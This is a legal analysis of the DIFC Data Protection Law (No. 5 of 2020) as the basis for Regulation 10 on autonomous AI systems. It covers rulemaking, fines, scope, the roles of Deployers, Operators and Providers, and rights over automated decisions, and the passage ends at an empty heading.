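# The DIFC Data Protection Law (No. 5 of 2020) as the legal basis for Regulation 10 on AI systems

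## The Law, Regulation 10 and who has power to make and enforce the rules

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) is a financial free zone in Dubai that dates from 2004 and has its own civil and commercial laws and courts. According to the regulator's official web page, DIFC's *Commissioner of Data Protection*, it was the first jurisdiction in the Gulf Cooperation Council to enact a data protection law, in that same year. The current statute, DIFC's *Data Protection Law* (2020), DIFC Law No. 5 of 2020 ("the Law"), replaced a 2007 law on 1 July 2020. It deliberately resembles European data protection law; DIFC (2024) described the Law as part of a bid for "adequacy", a finding by jurisdictions such as the United Kingdom that DIFC protects personal data well enough to receive it freely.

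DIFC regulates artificial intelligence through the Law. The AI rules are in Regulation 10 of DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023) ("the Regulations"), headed "Personal Data Processed Through Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems", and have applied since 1 September 2023. They are linked to the Law by Article 5(b), which says that one purpose of the Law is to protect people's rights, including "how such rights apply to the protection of Personal Data in emerging technologies".

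Both texts use the same roles. A data subject is the living person whom personal data identify or could identify. A Controller determines, alone or with others, the purposes and means of processing the data, and a Processor processes them on the Controller's behalf. "Processing" covers nearly anything one can do with data, from collection to erasure. If a DIFC bank decides to score loan applicants with software that an outside company runs on the bank's instructions, the bank is the Controller, the company is the Processor and each applicant is a data subject.

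An amending law changed parts of the Law in July 2025. The consolidated text of March 2022 does not include those changes, so anyone who needs the exact wording of an Article should check it in DIFC's legal database. The amended laws are available there, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIFC announces enactment of amendments to select DIFC legislation*.

### How a Regulation comes into being

The Ruler of Dubai makes the Law. The Board of Directors of the DIFC Authority ("the Board") makes the Regulations. The DIFC Commissioner of Data Protection ("the Commissioner") administers and enforces both. It is easy to assume that the Commissioner, as the regulator, also wrote Regulation 10 into force, but the Commissioner does not make Regulations alone. Under the Law the process runs as follows:

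1. The Commissioner prepares a draft and submits it to the Board for approval, under Article 46(3)(i) and (j). Article 53(2) lets the Commissioner propose Regulations on any matter that helps people administer and apply the Law or that furthers its purposes.
2. The Commissioner publishes the draft with a summary and a statement of its substance and purpose, as Article 53(5) requires.
3. The DIFC Authority invites comments. Article 53(6) gives the public at least 30 days from publication, unless the Board sets another period.
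4. The Board makes the Regulation under Article 53(1), after consulting the Commissioner.

The Board needs the Commissioner's view but not their consent. It can apparently also act without a proposal from the Commissioner, since Article 53(1) lists matters "related to the application of the Law" separately from matters that the Commissioner has proposed. Under Article 53(7), the publication and comment requirements do not apply if the Commissioner concludes that delay would harm the interests of DIFC or of a data subject, so the 30 days for comment are not guaranteed. Article 53 also contains no duty to answer comments.

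Schedule 1 defines Regulations as legislation made by the Board, although some of the Law's wording could suggest that the Commissioner makes them. Article 47(3) refers to "Regulations published by the Commissioner", but given the definition, "published" probably doesn't mean "made". Article 46(3)(g) lists setting fine schedules among the Commissioner's powers, while Article 53(2)(c) treats the same schedules as proposals to the Board. Consistent with the definition, Dubai Media Incorporated's *Mohammed bin Rashid enacts new DIFC Data Protection Law* (2020) reported that the Board had issued the Regulations that accompanied the new Law.

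The roles also overlap in practice. DIFC's page names Jacques Visser as Commissioner, and the 2023 and 2025 consultation papers list him as Chief Legal Officer of the DIFC Authority and the recipient of public comments. Article 46(5) requires the Commissioner to act independently and accept no instructions, but when the Board consults him, it is also consulting the Authority's own chief lawyer.

Article 47 allows the Commissioner to set up an advisory committee, which may draft Regulations, but the Board decides whether to adopt them. The DIFC entry in the Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024) describes such a committee for Regulation 10, with members from privacy bodies such as the Future of Privacy Forum. The committee's work includes a certification process for high-risk systems.

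### What binds and what only guides

Schedule 1 of the Law classifies the texts by legal force. The Ruler makes DIFC Law. The Board makes Regulations under the Law, and these are "binding in nature". Guidance is "indicative and non-binding", and includes any standard or code of practice that the Board issues as well as the Commissioner's own guidance. A company that departs from a guidance note on AI has not broken the Law by that alone, though the note presumably shows how the Commissioner will interpret the Regulation. However, Article 53(3) lets the Board incorporate a standard into the Regulations by reference, and the people it covers must then generally comply with it as if it were part of the Regulations.

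Paragraph 1(1)(l) of the same Schedule provides that "this Law includes any Regulations made under this Law". This rule of interpretation means that a power to act on a breach of the Law also covers a breach of Regulation 10. DIFC's *Consultation Paper No. 1* (2025) relied on the rule when it proposed shortening "Law and/or these Regulations" to "Law" throughout the statute, because the longer phrase was redundant.

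A Regulation ranks below the Data Protection Law. Schedule 1 has no express rule for a conflict between them, but subordinate legislation ordinarily cannot override the statute that authorises it. If Regulation 10 contradicts an Article of the Law, the Article should prevail.

### Is the power wide enough for rules on AI?

Article 53(1)(a) allows Regulations on "any matters related to the application of the Law". The words "any" and "related to" are very broad, so this power probably covers most of what a regulator might want to require of AI systems. Article 53(2) adds matters that further the Law's purposes, one of which concerns emerging technologies. Under Article 53(4), a Regulation that cites one power also draws on every other power that could support it, which guards against technical slips.

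DIFC justified Regulation 10 on similar grounds. Its *Consultation Paper No. 2* (2023) called the draft "a small but important first step" that would emphasise requirements already in the Law, such as clear notice to the people affected. The paper contrasted this with attempts elsewhere to regulate the content of algorithms. It described generative and large language model systems as "a vastly unknown quantity", but argued that DIFC could still direct how Controllers and Processors used personal data in them.

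The examples in Article 53(2) are administrative: complaint procedures, appeals, fees, forms, the register of notifications and so on. A court that read the general words in light of those examples might hold that Regulations can only administer the Law, not create new duties. But the list opens with "including but not limited to", and it illustrates the Commissioner's power to propose Regulations, not the Board's power in Article 53(1)(a).

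Article 65(1) supports a better objection. It expressly empowers the Board to exempt Controllers from the Law, which would be unnecessary if "any matters" already covered everything. The reply is that removing something the statute imposes is a bigger step than adding a duty that serves its purposes, so one would expect an exemption to need special authority.

The Law applies to the processing of personal data, so it could not support a rule for a system that handles none. Regulation 10 has a secure legal basis where it spells out an existing Article. If it creates something the Law lacks, such as the Autonomous Systems Officer whom some users of AI must appoint for high-risk processing, the validity of that addition depends entirely on how broadly a court reads Article 53.

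No DIFC Court ruling appears to have tested that. The nearest reported case concerned a decision of the Commissioner. According to Legal Wires (2020), the Dubai Financial Services Authority, DIFC's financial regulator, challenged a June 2018 finding that it had contravened the 2007 law. It argued that the resulting directions were disproportionate and legally flawed, and the Court allowed its appeal in August 2020. The Court is evidently willing to overrule the Commissioner, but the case does not show whether it would strike down a Regulation. A company could presumably challenge the validity of Regulation 10 in an appeal under Article 63, which gives any Controller or Processor whom the Commissioner finds in breach 30 days to appeal.

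### The amendments of 2023 and the proposals of 2026

Regulation 10 went through the Article 53 procedure in four and a half months. Baker McKenzie (2023) reported a 30-day consultation that opened on 18 April 2023 and closed on 17 May. That is 30 days only if the day of publication is counted, but this doesn't matter because the Board has the power to set another period. The consultation paper also covered new rules on data breaches and digital marketing. It included six questions for the public on AI, one of which was whether data protection principles were a reasonable starting point for regulating such systems at all.

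The terminology changed between DIFC's 2023 paper and the final Regulation. The paper called the systems "Digital Enablement Technology Systems" and described the obligations of Controllers and Processors. The final Regulation uses "Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems" in its heading and includes a part on the obligations of "Deployers and Operators", two roles that the Law does not define.

On 1 September 2023, DIFC's Director of Data Protection announced on LinkedIn that the Authority had released Regulation 10. It entered into force the same day, according to DataGuidance's *DIFC*, so although firms had known the draft since April, they had no time to adjust to the final text before it bound them. DIFC itself announced the amendments on 7 September, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023).

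The next round began in June 2026 with Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026, and comments closed on 18 July. Gulf News' *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance* (2026) again described the consultation as lasting 30 days. Hadef & Partners' *AI and data privacy* (2026) summarised the proposals as mostly changes to Regulation 10, plus a new Regulation 11 on accreditation and certification. DIFC's announcement, which Mid-East.Info's *DIFC Announces Consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026) carried, also mentioned new powers for the Commissioner to recognise certification schemes. The Board can add to the Commissioner's powers without going back to the Ruler, because Article 46(1) gives the Commissioner whatever powers the Law "and any Regulation" confer.

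As of early December 2026, DIFC does not appear to have enacted the 2026 proposals, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. In 2023, the new rules took effect 107 days after comments closed. The same interval would have brought the 2026 changes into force on 2 November. Anyone applying Regulation 10 should first check for a new consolidated version.

### Directions and fines

The Commissioner can discover a breach through an audit, a demand for documents or a complaint from a data subject. Regulation 6.2 specifically addresses complaints of unfair or deceptive practices and expressly refers to Regulation 10. A firm that misleads the public about its certification or the codes it follows could clearly face such a complaint.

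The Commissioner may issue a direction under Article 59 if satisfied that a Controller or Processor has contravened the Law or the Regulations. The direction orders the firm to do something or to stop doing it, and can forbid processing particular data, or processing for a particular purpose or in a particular manner. It may well be the strongest tool in the statute for AI, because a firm that may no longer process personal data for the purpose its system serves has to switch the system off. The firm has 14 days to ask the Commissioner for a review, and it may seek judicial review. If the firm disobeys, the Commissioner can ask the Court to order compliance.

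Article 61 makes a breach of the Regulations a contravention of the Law, but it applies only to "a Controller or Processor". It therefore covers a person with duties under Regulation 10 only if they are one or the other.

Article 62(2) then allows an administrative fine for each contravention in Schedule 2, up to the maximum there. The lines that matter most for AI, with the changes of July 2025, are these:

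| Article | Failure | Maximum fine (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Breaking the general principles, such as fair and transparent processing | 50,000 |
| 19 | Not completing the annual assessment | 25,000 (new in 2025) |
| 20 | No impact assessment before high-risk processing | 50,000 (20,000 before 2025) |
| 29 to 31 | Not giving data subjects the required information | 75,000 |
| 34 | Violating the right to object to processing | 100,000 |
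| 38 | Violating the rights over automated decisions | 100,000 |
| 59 | Disobeying a direction | 75,000 |

The March 2022 version of Schedule 2 lists no fine for Regulation 10, which did not yet exist. The 2025 amendments do not seem to have added one, since Hadef & Partners' *An analysis of adopted amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law* lists changes only to the fines for Articles 19, 20 and 28. Regulation 7.1.1 is worded as if the Commissioner can use Article 62(2) for a breach of "the Law or the Regulations", but Article 62(2) covers only contraventions "referred to in Schedule 2". When conduct breaches both Regulation 10 and a listed Article, as when a firm starts high-risk processing without an impact assessment, the Commissioner can impose the fine listed for that Article.

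A breach of Regulation 10 alone falls under the general fine in Article 62(3), which has no cap. The Commissioner must consider the amount "appropriate and proportionate", given the seriousness of the breach and the risk of actual harm. The Commissioner may also add a general fine to a scheduled one, so the figures in the table do not limit what a firm could pay in total. The lack of an entry for Regulation 10 in that table does little to weaken the Regulation, but it makes fines less predictable, because a firm that breaches only the Regulation has no published figure to plan around.

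Each fine starts with a written notice of the alleged facts and the amount. The firm may object, and the Commissioner cannot collect the fine while the objection is open. If the Commissioner confirms the fine, the firm has 30 days to go to Court. In an appeal under Article 63, though, the firm may rely only on material that the Commissioner had when making the finding, so test results or system logs produced later cannot support its case.

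### The right to sue

Fines go to the Commissioner and do not compensate the person harmed by the breach. The main gain for that person in recent years is Article 64A, a direct right to sue, which DIFC Amendment Law No. 1 of 2025 added with effect from 15 July 2025. DLA Piper's *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025) called it the most significant of the amendments. According to the firm, a data subject could previously ask a court for compensation only after complaining to the Commissioner, and only if the Commissioner declined to act or took action the data subject disagreed with. DIFC's 2025 consultation paper described the old position similarly.

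The older Article 64 is hard to reconcile with that description. Under it, a data subject who suffers "material or non-material damage" through a contravention of the Law or the Regulations "may apply to the Court for compensation", with no mention of a prior complaint. The complaint-first route fits Article 63(2) much better, because that provision lets a data subject appeal against a finding by the Commissioner, who must therefore have made a finding first.

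In its paper, DIFC conceded that the Law already gave a right to seek compensation, but objected that claimants had to prove actual loss. That is difficult for someone who was distressed by the misuse of data but lost no money. Yet "non-material damage" would ordinarily include distress, so on the text alone Article 64A removes a doubt more than it creates a right. The doubt still mattered, because a claimant would be reluctant to go straight to court when the authority behind the statute reads it as directing people to the Commissioner first.

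Under Article 64A, data subjects can now go directly to the DIFC Courts and can still complain to the Commissioner if they prefer, as Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* confirms. The new definition of damage, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *DIFC data protection law update increases claims risk*, includes "damage not involving financial loss, such as distress". A breach of Regulation 10 should be grounds for a claim, because references to "this Law" include the Regulations.

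Controllers carry most of the liability under the new Article, as they did under the old one. In the loan-scoring example, the bank would be liable for the damage. The outside company would be liable only if it had broken a duty the Law places on Processors or gone beyond the bank's lawful instructions. Where both are responsible, Article 64(3) makes each liable for the entire damage, so the applicant can recover the full sum from whichever is easier to pursue, but only once.

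## Which systems are covered, who is responsible and what purposes are allowed

Regulation 10 has no territorial rule of its own. Under Regulation 1.1.2, the Regulations apply to "any person to whom the Law applies", so whether Regulation 10 covers an AI system depends first on Article 6 of the Law.

### Territorial scope

The Law applies to a Controller or Processor incorporated in DIFC wherever it processes data. It also applies to a company incorporated elsewhere if that company processes personal data in DIFC "as part of stable arrangements", and the Law then covers that processing, including any transfers out of DIFC. Since July 2025, the rule for companies incorporated elsewhere has also named Sub-processors, meaning a Processor's subcontractors, according to Kennedys' *The Dubai International Financial Centre amends the Data Protection Law*.

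The 2025 amendments removed two limits from Article 6(3). The old text excluded foreign companies that processed data in DIFC only "on an occasional basis". Hadef & Partners argues that without those words, even a one-time contract may bring a foreign company under the law, because DIFC's guidance treats any valid "legally binding or recognised agreement or relationship" as a stable arrangement. The amendments also deleted Article 6(3)(c), under which processing took place in DIFC when the equipment or staff used for it were physically there. Baker McKenzie thinks the position has not changed in substance, while DLA Piper leaves open whether the Commissioner will now interpret "in the DIFC" more broadly.

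This matters for AI because the servers are often outside DIFC. Suppose a DIFC bank buys a customer-service chatbot that a vendor in Singapore built and runs on servers there. The Law covers the bank because it is incorporated in DIFC. Under the old text, the vendor had a good argument that it processed nothing in DIFC. That argument is weaker now, since customers type their messages in DIFC and the vendor arguably collects them there. Hadef & Partners gives a similar example, in which an outside vendor's contract with a DIFC purchaser leads to data collection in DIFC, and concludes that the vendor may have to comply. The firm also cites a 2024 DIFC Court decision about the ride-hailing company Careem, which used pick-up and drop-off points in DIFC.

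In its 2025 consultation paper, DIFC proposed extending the Law to any foreign company that offers goods or services to people in DIFC or monitors their behaviour there. The final amendments left this out, so the Law does not cover a foreign chatbot company merely because it markets to DIFC residents. But a resident who accepts the company's terms of use has presumably made a legally binding agreement with it. If the Commissioner also treats typing into a chatbot in DIFC as processing in DIFC, the Law would still cover much of what the dropped proposal would have covered.

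Article 6(4) excludes people who process data for purely personal or household activities with no connection to a commercial purpose. The Law therefore doesn't apply to someone who asks a chatbot to help with a wedding speech, but it does apply to an employee who pastes a client's file into the same chatbot.

### What counts as a System

Regulation 10.1.1(a) defines a System as a machine-based system that operates "in an autonomous or semi-autonomous manner" and can both process personal data, for purposes that humans or the system itself define, and generate output from that processing. The word "can" makes this a test of capability, so a chatbot that could handle customer names is a System even when nobody gives it any.

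The Regulation does not define "autonomous". In non-binding guidance, printed in footnotes to the Regulation, DIFC says it adapted the definition of a System from OECD guidelines and the draft EU AI Act. The guidance excludes "purely automated systems", which have no autonomy and "whose operation is deterministically controlled by humans", because the Law already has provisions on automated processing. If the bank's software rejects every loan applicant who earns less than a fixed amount, it is not a System, although the Law's rules on automated decisions may still protect the applicant.

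"Deterministically" is more sensibly read as describing software for which people specified how to get from input to output, and the phrase "controlled by humans" supports that reading. A credit model that has learned its weights from past loans is deterministic in the computing sense, because it will usually give the same score for the same application. It would be odd if that took it outside Regulation 10, since no human wrote the rule it applies. Clyde & Co also reads the definition as covering both predictive and generative systems. A firm with a learned but fixed model should probably assume that it has a System.

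### Systems that resemble real people

A System consists of data, such as its program code. If a System resembles the appearance or behaviour of an identifiable person, the guidance on Regulation 10.1 treats any use of it as processing that person's data, even if nobody intended the resemblance and the System handles no other personal data. For example, if the bank's chatbot speaks in a voice that people recognise as a particular actor's, the actor would have the rights of a data subject.

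The Law probably does not fully support this. Schedule 1 defines personal data as information "referring to" an identified or identifiable person. A voice cloned from the actor's recordings easily fits that definition. A synthetic voice that happens to resemble that of someone its designers have never heard of does not obviously refer to that person. Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) is more cautious than the guidance and concludes only that using such a System "may" amount to processing. The definition covers only living people, so an avatar of the bank's late founder raises no issue under this rule.

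### Deployer, Operator and Provider

The Deployer is the person under whose authority, on whose direction or for whose benefit a System operates, or who receives the benefit of its operation or output. A person can be a Deployer without hosting the System or determining any of its purposes. A Provider develops a System, or has one developed, to supply it to others. An Operator is a Provider that operates or supervises the System for a Deployer and on the Deployer's direction.

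In the chatbot example, the bank is the Deployer, and the vendor is both Provider and Operator. Other arrangements give different results:

| Arrangement | Bank | Others |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor builds the chatbot and runs it for the bank | Deployer | Vendor: Provider and Operator |
| The vendor builds it and the bank runs it | Deployer | Vendor: Provider only |
| The bank builds and runs it for its own use | Deployer | None |
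| The vendor builds it and a separate IT company runs it | Deployer | Vendor: Provider only; IT company: no role in Regulation 10 |

The last row looks like a drafting mistake. Only a Provider can be an Operator, so a company that runs someone else's software for the bank and supplies no System of its own is not an Operator. It is still an ordinary Processor under the Law if it handles personal data on the bank's behalf. Summaries of the Regulation tend to blur these distinctions. Waystone's *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, for example, describes a third-party vendor that supplies a system as the Operator, but under the Regulation's wording a vendor that only supplies a system is just a Provider.

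That difference matters because Regulation 10.3.4 gives no deemed status to Providers. A vendor that sells the chatbot but does not handle the bank's data may be neither a Controller nor a Processor, and Article 61 covers only those two, even though Regulation 10.3.2 appears to include Providers when it forbids any "person" to "provide" or "offer" a non-compliant System for commercial use. The guidance seems to reflect this limit, since it calls for Deployers and Operators, as the visible parties, to answer for compliance and to get contractual assurances from developers.

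The vendor's position changes if it keeps customers' conversations to train its next product, because it is then using the data for its own purposes. Under Article 24(9), a Processor that infringes the Law by determining the purposes and means of processing becomes a Controller for that processing. Regulation 10.2.1 also requires Deployers and Operators to follow Article 9 when they use personal data to train a System.

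### The deeming rule

Under Regulation 10.3.4, a Deployer "shall be deemed to act as a Controller" and an Operator as a Processor. This applies under both Regulation 10 and the Law, so a Deployer takes on all of a Controller's duties and liabilities, and an Operator takes on all of a Processor's. Several Deployers of one System can be Joint Controllers, and Article 23 then requires them to divide their responsibilities in a written agreement.

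A Controller has to determine the purposes of processing. If a System defines some of its own purposes, the firm that uses it could say that no person determined them, leaving the data subject with nobody to hold responsible. The drafters were worried about this gap, which is why the guidance calls the deeming provisions "essential". The guidance compares the System to an employee and says the Deployer should be liable for what the System does, just as it may be liable for what its staff do. The Deployer should also keep the System within limits, as it would train its staff to follow the privacy policy.

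In most cases the gap is smaller than the guidance suggests. A bank that installs a chatbot to answer customers has decided why and by what means it will process their data, so it is a Controller under the ordinary definition, even if it can't predict every step the chatbot takes. The deeming rule changes the result only for Deployers who decide very little, such as a subsidiary that receives reports about its customers from a System that its parent company chose and configured.

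There are good arguments that a Regulation can make such a company a Controller. Article 53 requires only that a Regulation concern a matter related to the Law's application, and who must comply with the Law is surely such a matter. References to the Law include the Regulations, so the definition of Controller and Regulation 10.3.4 can also be read together as parts of a single text. The definitions in Schedule 1 apply "unless the context indicates otherwise", which leaves some room for a special rule for AI. The deeming rule also serves the purpose in Article 5(b).

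The Regulation contradicts the statutory test, because a Deployer qualifies "without regard to" whether it determines any purposes. The rule that the Law includes the Regulations doesn't solve this, because it covers only Regulations "made under this Law", and whether the Board had the power to make this one is in dispute. Article 24(9) of the Law itself deems someone to be a Controller, so the Ruler evidently knew how to do this when that was the aim. The Board has an express power to exempt Controllers but none to create new ones. A court might be especially reluctant to find an implied power that would expose more people to fines.

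The employee analogy fits only part of the rule. An employer is responsible for its staff because they work under its authority and for its benefit, and a bank is responsible for its chatbot for the same reason. But the definition of Deployer also includes anyone who receives the benefit of "any output", whereas nobody is liable for another company's employee merely because that employee's work was useful to them. Read literally, the definition makes a business customer that gets a helpful answer from the bank's chatbot a Deployer, and so a Controller, which can't be what the drafters wanted.

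A court would therefore probably uphold the deeming rule against a Deployer that authorised or directed the System, especially since such a Deployer is usually already a Controller. If a Deployer only benefits from the System, I expect the court would read the definition narrowly or refuse to apply the rule.

### Can a System choose its own purposes?

Article 9(1)(c) requires "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes determined at the time of collection". Regulation 10.3.2(a) seems to depart from this by allowing the commercial use of a System that defines purposes for itself, provided that it does so solely on the basis of human-defined principles and within human-defined constraints. Such a System may define a purpose years after a bank collected the data.

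Regulation 10.3.2(a) and Article 9 are compatible if the Regulation adds a condition rather than granting a permission. It is worded as a prohibition on using a System unless the System meets the test. Meeting the test lifts that prohibition, but Article 9 still applies, and a Regulation could not override it anyway. Article 9(1)(d) allows processing that is "not incompatible" with the purposes determined at collection, so a purpose that the System defines later can be lawful if it is compatible with one that the bank specified at the start.

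The new purpose also needs a lawful basis under Article 10. Customers' earlier consent will rarely provide one, because Article 12(3) requires separate consent for each purpose and a customer can't have consented to a purpose that did not yet exist. The bank would have to ask for new consent or rely on another basis, such as its legitimate interests.

Suppose the bank tells customers that it will use their messages and transaction records to answer queries and protect accounts from fraud. It allows the System to define new fraud checks under three principles: a check must look for misuse of the customer's own account, use only those records and do nothing except alert a member of staff. The System detects that thieves often make several tiny payments before a large transfer, and it starts checking for that sequence. This new purpose is allowed because it is within the principles and compatible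 with fraud protection, and Article 13(3) recognises necessary and proportionate fraud prevention as a legitimate interest. The example is safe because the System has really only found a new method for an old purpose. The closer a self-defined purpose is to a step within an existing one, the easier it is to satisfy Article 9.

Suppose the System infers from the tone and timing of messages that some customers are short of money, and starts to rank them as prospects for expensive loans. This fails Regulation 10.3.2(a), because none of the bank's principles allows it, and Article 9(1)(d), because selling loans to people in difficulty is not compatible with answering their queries or preventing fraud. If one of the bank's principles had been to "find ways to increase revenue", the ranking might satisfy the wording of the Regulation, but it would still breach Article 9.

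The bank may have been in breach before the System ranked anyone. Regulation 10.3.2(a) requires that a System be "capable" of processing personal data only for permitted purposes, so a System that can process it for other purposes fails even if it never does so. The guidance adds that the principles must be exhaustive, detailed and "hard coded", so that the System cannot change them. Modern language models don't fit that description well, because developers influence them through training and written instructions, neither of which guarantees that a model will stay within its limits. A firm would have a better chance of complying if it enforced the limits outside the model, with ordinary software that controls which records the System can open and what actions it can take.

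For some high-risk uses, Regulation 10.3.3 removes the option of self-defined purposes altogether.

### The design concepts

Regulation 10.3.1 lists five concepts for the design of any System that may affect a data subject, "negatively or positively". Regulation 10.3.2(b) makes compliance with them a condition of commercial use. Most of them build on duties in DIFC's Law:

| Concept | Requirement in Regulation 10.3.1 | Nearest duty in the Law |
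|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Algorithmic decisions and the history of the data behind them should be unbiased | Fair processing, Article 9(1)(b); accurate data, Article 9(1)(h) |
| Fair | Treat people equally regardless of race, gender and similar factors; avoid or mitigate bias | Fair processing, Article 9(1)(b) |
| Transparent | Explain processing in non-technical terms, with supporting evidence | Transparent processing, Article 9(1)(b) |
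| Secure | Keep data confidential and prevent harmful breaches | Security, Articles 9(1)(j) and 14(2)(b) |
| Accountable | Have mechanisms for responsibility, such as internal controls or regular audits | Ability to demonstrate compliance, Articles 9(2) and 14(1) |

Article 14(3), on data protection by design and by default, most closely matches the list as a whole because it already requires Controllers and Processors to build the Law's principles into their processing.

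The Regulation's largest addition to the Law concerns fairness. Articles 9 and 14 do not mention race, gender or bias, so a firm could process data "fairly" in the older sense, without deceiving anyone, and still use a model that rejects more women than men. To find such a bias, a firm often needs to know which group each person belongs to, and some of that information, such as ethnic origin, is in the special categories that Article 11 protects. Article 11(k) permits processing this data when it is proportional and necessary to protect a person from potential bias or inaccurate decisions.

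The Regulation's security requirement is stricter than the Law's, at least on its face. Article 14(2) of the Law requires security appropriate to the risk, while Regulation 10.3.1(d) requires a System to "prevent data breaches", without qualification. No system can guarantee that it will prevent every breach, so the Commissioner will presumably apply the Law's standard.

The June 2026 consultation proposed adding safety to the list. Hadef & Partners (2026) describes safety as an expectation that Systems have safeguards to identify how they use data, assess risks of harm, including physical harm, and reduce discriminatory or biased outcomes. The proposals would also add the word "physical" to the security concept, which the firm connects with AI in devices and other physical forms. They would not change how responsibility is divided between Deployers and Operators.

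Bias and data use already fall within the Law, but physical harm is harder to fit in. If a hotel robot hits a guest because it misread data about where the guest was standing, the injury comes from processing personal data. An injury caused by a wheel falling off does not, and a data protection statute is a poor basis for regulating mechanical faults. Without the amendment, the nearest duty is in Article 14(2), which requires firms to take account of the risks their processing poses to data subjects.

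## Automated decisions and profiling: notice, objection and human review

Article 38 of the DIFC Data Protection Law may let a person demand human review of a serious decision that software has made about them. Regulation 10 adds duties to explain the System and to produce evidence about it. The two rules cover different cases, because Article 38 depends on whether a human took part in the decision and Regulation 10 on how autonomous the software is. Hadef & Partners' list of the material changes made in July 2025 includes none to the Articles on notice, objection or automated decisions, so the March 2022 wording of those Articles probably still applies.

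### The right to object to an automated decision

Article 38(1) gives data subjects the right to object to a decision "based solely on automated Processing, including Profiling", and to require a manual review of it. These rights apply only if the decision has legal consequences or "other seriously impactful consequences" for them. Profiling is automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their finances, health, behaviour or performance at work. Using a model to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan is profiling, but Article 38(1) applies only once the estimate leads to a decision.

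Article 38 gives no examples of seriously impactful consequences, but they presumably include the refusal of a mortgage and exclude the choice of a banner advertisement. The word "solely" is harder to interpret. If an employee approves every recommendation without reading it, the firm could argue that a human decided. Any firm could then avoid Article 38 by adding a nominal approval step, so the better test is whether the employee had the information and authority to decide differently.

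Under Article 38(2), the right does not apply if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the Controller;
- a law that applies to the Controller authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the data subject has given explicit consent.

Under Article 38(5), a Controller can rely on the exceptions for contracts and consent only if it has suitable safeguards, including at least "the ability for the Processing to be reviewed manually". The text doesn't expressly entitle the data subject to demand that review, but a review that only the Controller could start would do little to protect the data subject's rights.

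Article 38(5) does not cover the exception for decisions that a law authorises. Under Article 38(3), that exception includes any DIFC law on fraud, counter-terrorism, money laundering or tax evasion that requires processing with legal consequences. If such a law obliges a bank to block suspicious payments automatically, an adult customer cannot use Article 38 to demand a manual review. A fraud check that no law requires does not fall within the exception.

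The DIFC Commissioner's guidance, *Individuals' Rights to Access & Control Personal Data Processing* (2022), applies this rule to "DIFC law and policies and UAE law", although Article 38(3) mentions only DIFC law. Including UAE law makes practical sense, since federal rules on money laundering also apply in DIFC. But the guidance is not binding, so a firm that relies on a federal law should check whether that law contains its own safeguards. If it does, the law fits the ordinary exception regardless of the guidance. A policy is not a law, and it is hard to see how one could authorise anything under Article 38(2)(b).

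None of the exceptions applies to minors, whom Article 38(4) defines by the UAE's age of majority at the time. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) describes this as an absolute right to object to automated processing. That is slightly too broad, because minors can still object only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious consequences. For those decisions, the right applies even to fraud monitoring, because the fraud rule relies on an exception that excludes minors. If a bank's software freezes a 15-year-old's account, as a fraud law requires, the 15-year-old can demand a manual review, but an adult in the same position could not.

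Article 38(6) forbids decisions based solely on the automated processing of sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. The ban does not apply if the data subject has explicitly consented to that processing for specific purposes, or if the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest under a law with suitable safeguards. Otherwise, it applies even if nobody objects, and it covers any decision "affecting" a person, however minor the effect.

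Under the ban's wording, an insurer whose model combines medical records with age and income could argue that its decision is not based solely on sensitive data. A court should probably reject that argument, because otherwise a firm could avoid the ban by adding one non-sensitive field.

### The difference from European law

Article 38 resembles Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and Al Tamimi & Company's *DIFC DP Law* calls the rights in the two laws "generally comparable". But the default is different. Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice treated this as a prohibition in principle, so a European firm needs an exception before it automates the decision. A DIFC firm can automate the decision without an exception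 and wait to see whether anyone objects.

Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2024) summarises the DIFC rule as a "qualified right not to be subject to" automated decisions, which is the European wording rather than DIFC's. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, the GDPR guarantees people the right to obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision, while Article 38(5) of the DIFC law guarantees only manual review. The DIFC law is stricter about minors, for whom Article 22 of the GDPR has no separate rule.

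European law may still influence how the Commissioner reads Article 38. DIFC's 2022 guidance recommends reading it alongside UK and EU law, and DIFC's *Frequently Asked Questions* refers firms to the UK regulator's guidance on most topics that the Commissioner has not covered. This advice has become harder to follow because the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with looser rules. Under both systems, a decision can still count as automated if the human role is purely formal. The UK act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and the SCHUFA ruling held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. There is little local practice to compare with these sources, and Baker McKenzie reported no DIFC enforcement over AI or automated decisions as of December 2024.

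### The general right to object

Article 34 covers data processing, whether or not it leads to a decision. Under Article 34(1)(a), people can object to processing "on reasonable grounds" relating to their particular situation, but only if the Controller's lawful basis is a public task, official authority or legitimate interests. The right does not apply to processing that is necessary for a contract. If the basis is consent, people can withdraw it under Article 32.

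Once a person has given reasonable grounds for objecting, Article 34(2) presumes that the objection is justified unless the Controller can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests and rights. While the objection is in dispute, Article 35 lets the person require the Controller to restrict its use of the data, mostly to storage. If the objection succeeds, the Controller must stop processing the data and then delete, anonymise or otherwise secure them under Article 22.

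The 2022 guidance lists public tasks and legitimate interests as situations in which the right to object "may be limited". This blurs the rule, because Article 34(1)(a) applies only to those two lawful bases, although the Controller can sometimes override the objection. The guidance also lists research and statistical purposes, which Article 34 does not mention.

The rule is stricter for direct marketing, which people can object to at any time without giving reasons. The objection also covers profiling for marketing. Before a firm first discloses people's data to third parties for direct marketing, it must inform them and expressly offer them the chance to object. The guidance suggests that a firm keep an objector's details on a suppression list, because if it deleted them, it might later buy the same address and write to it again.

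### When advance notice defeats an objection

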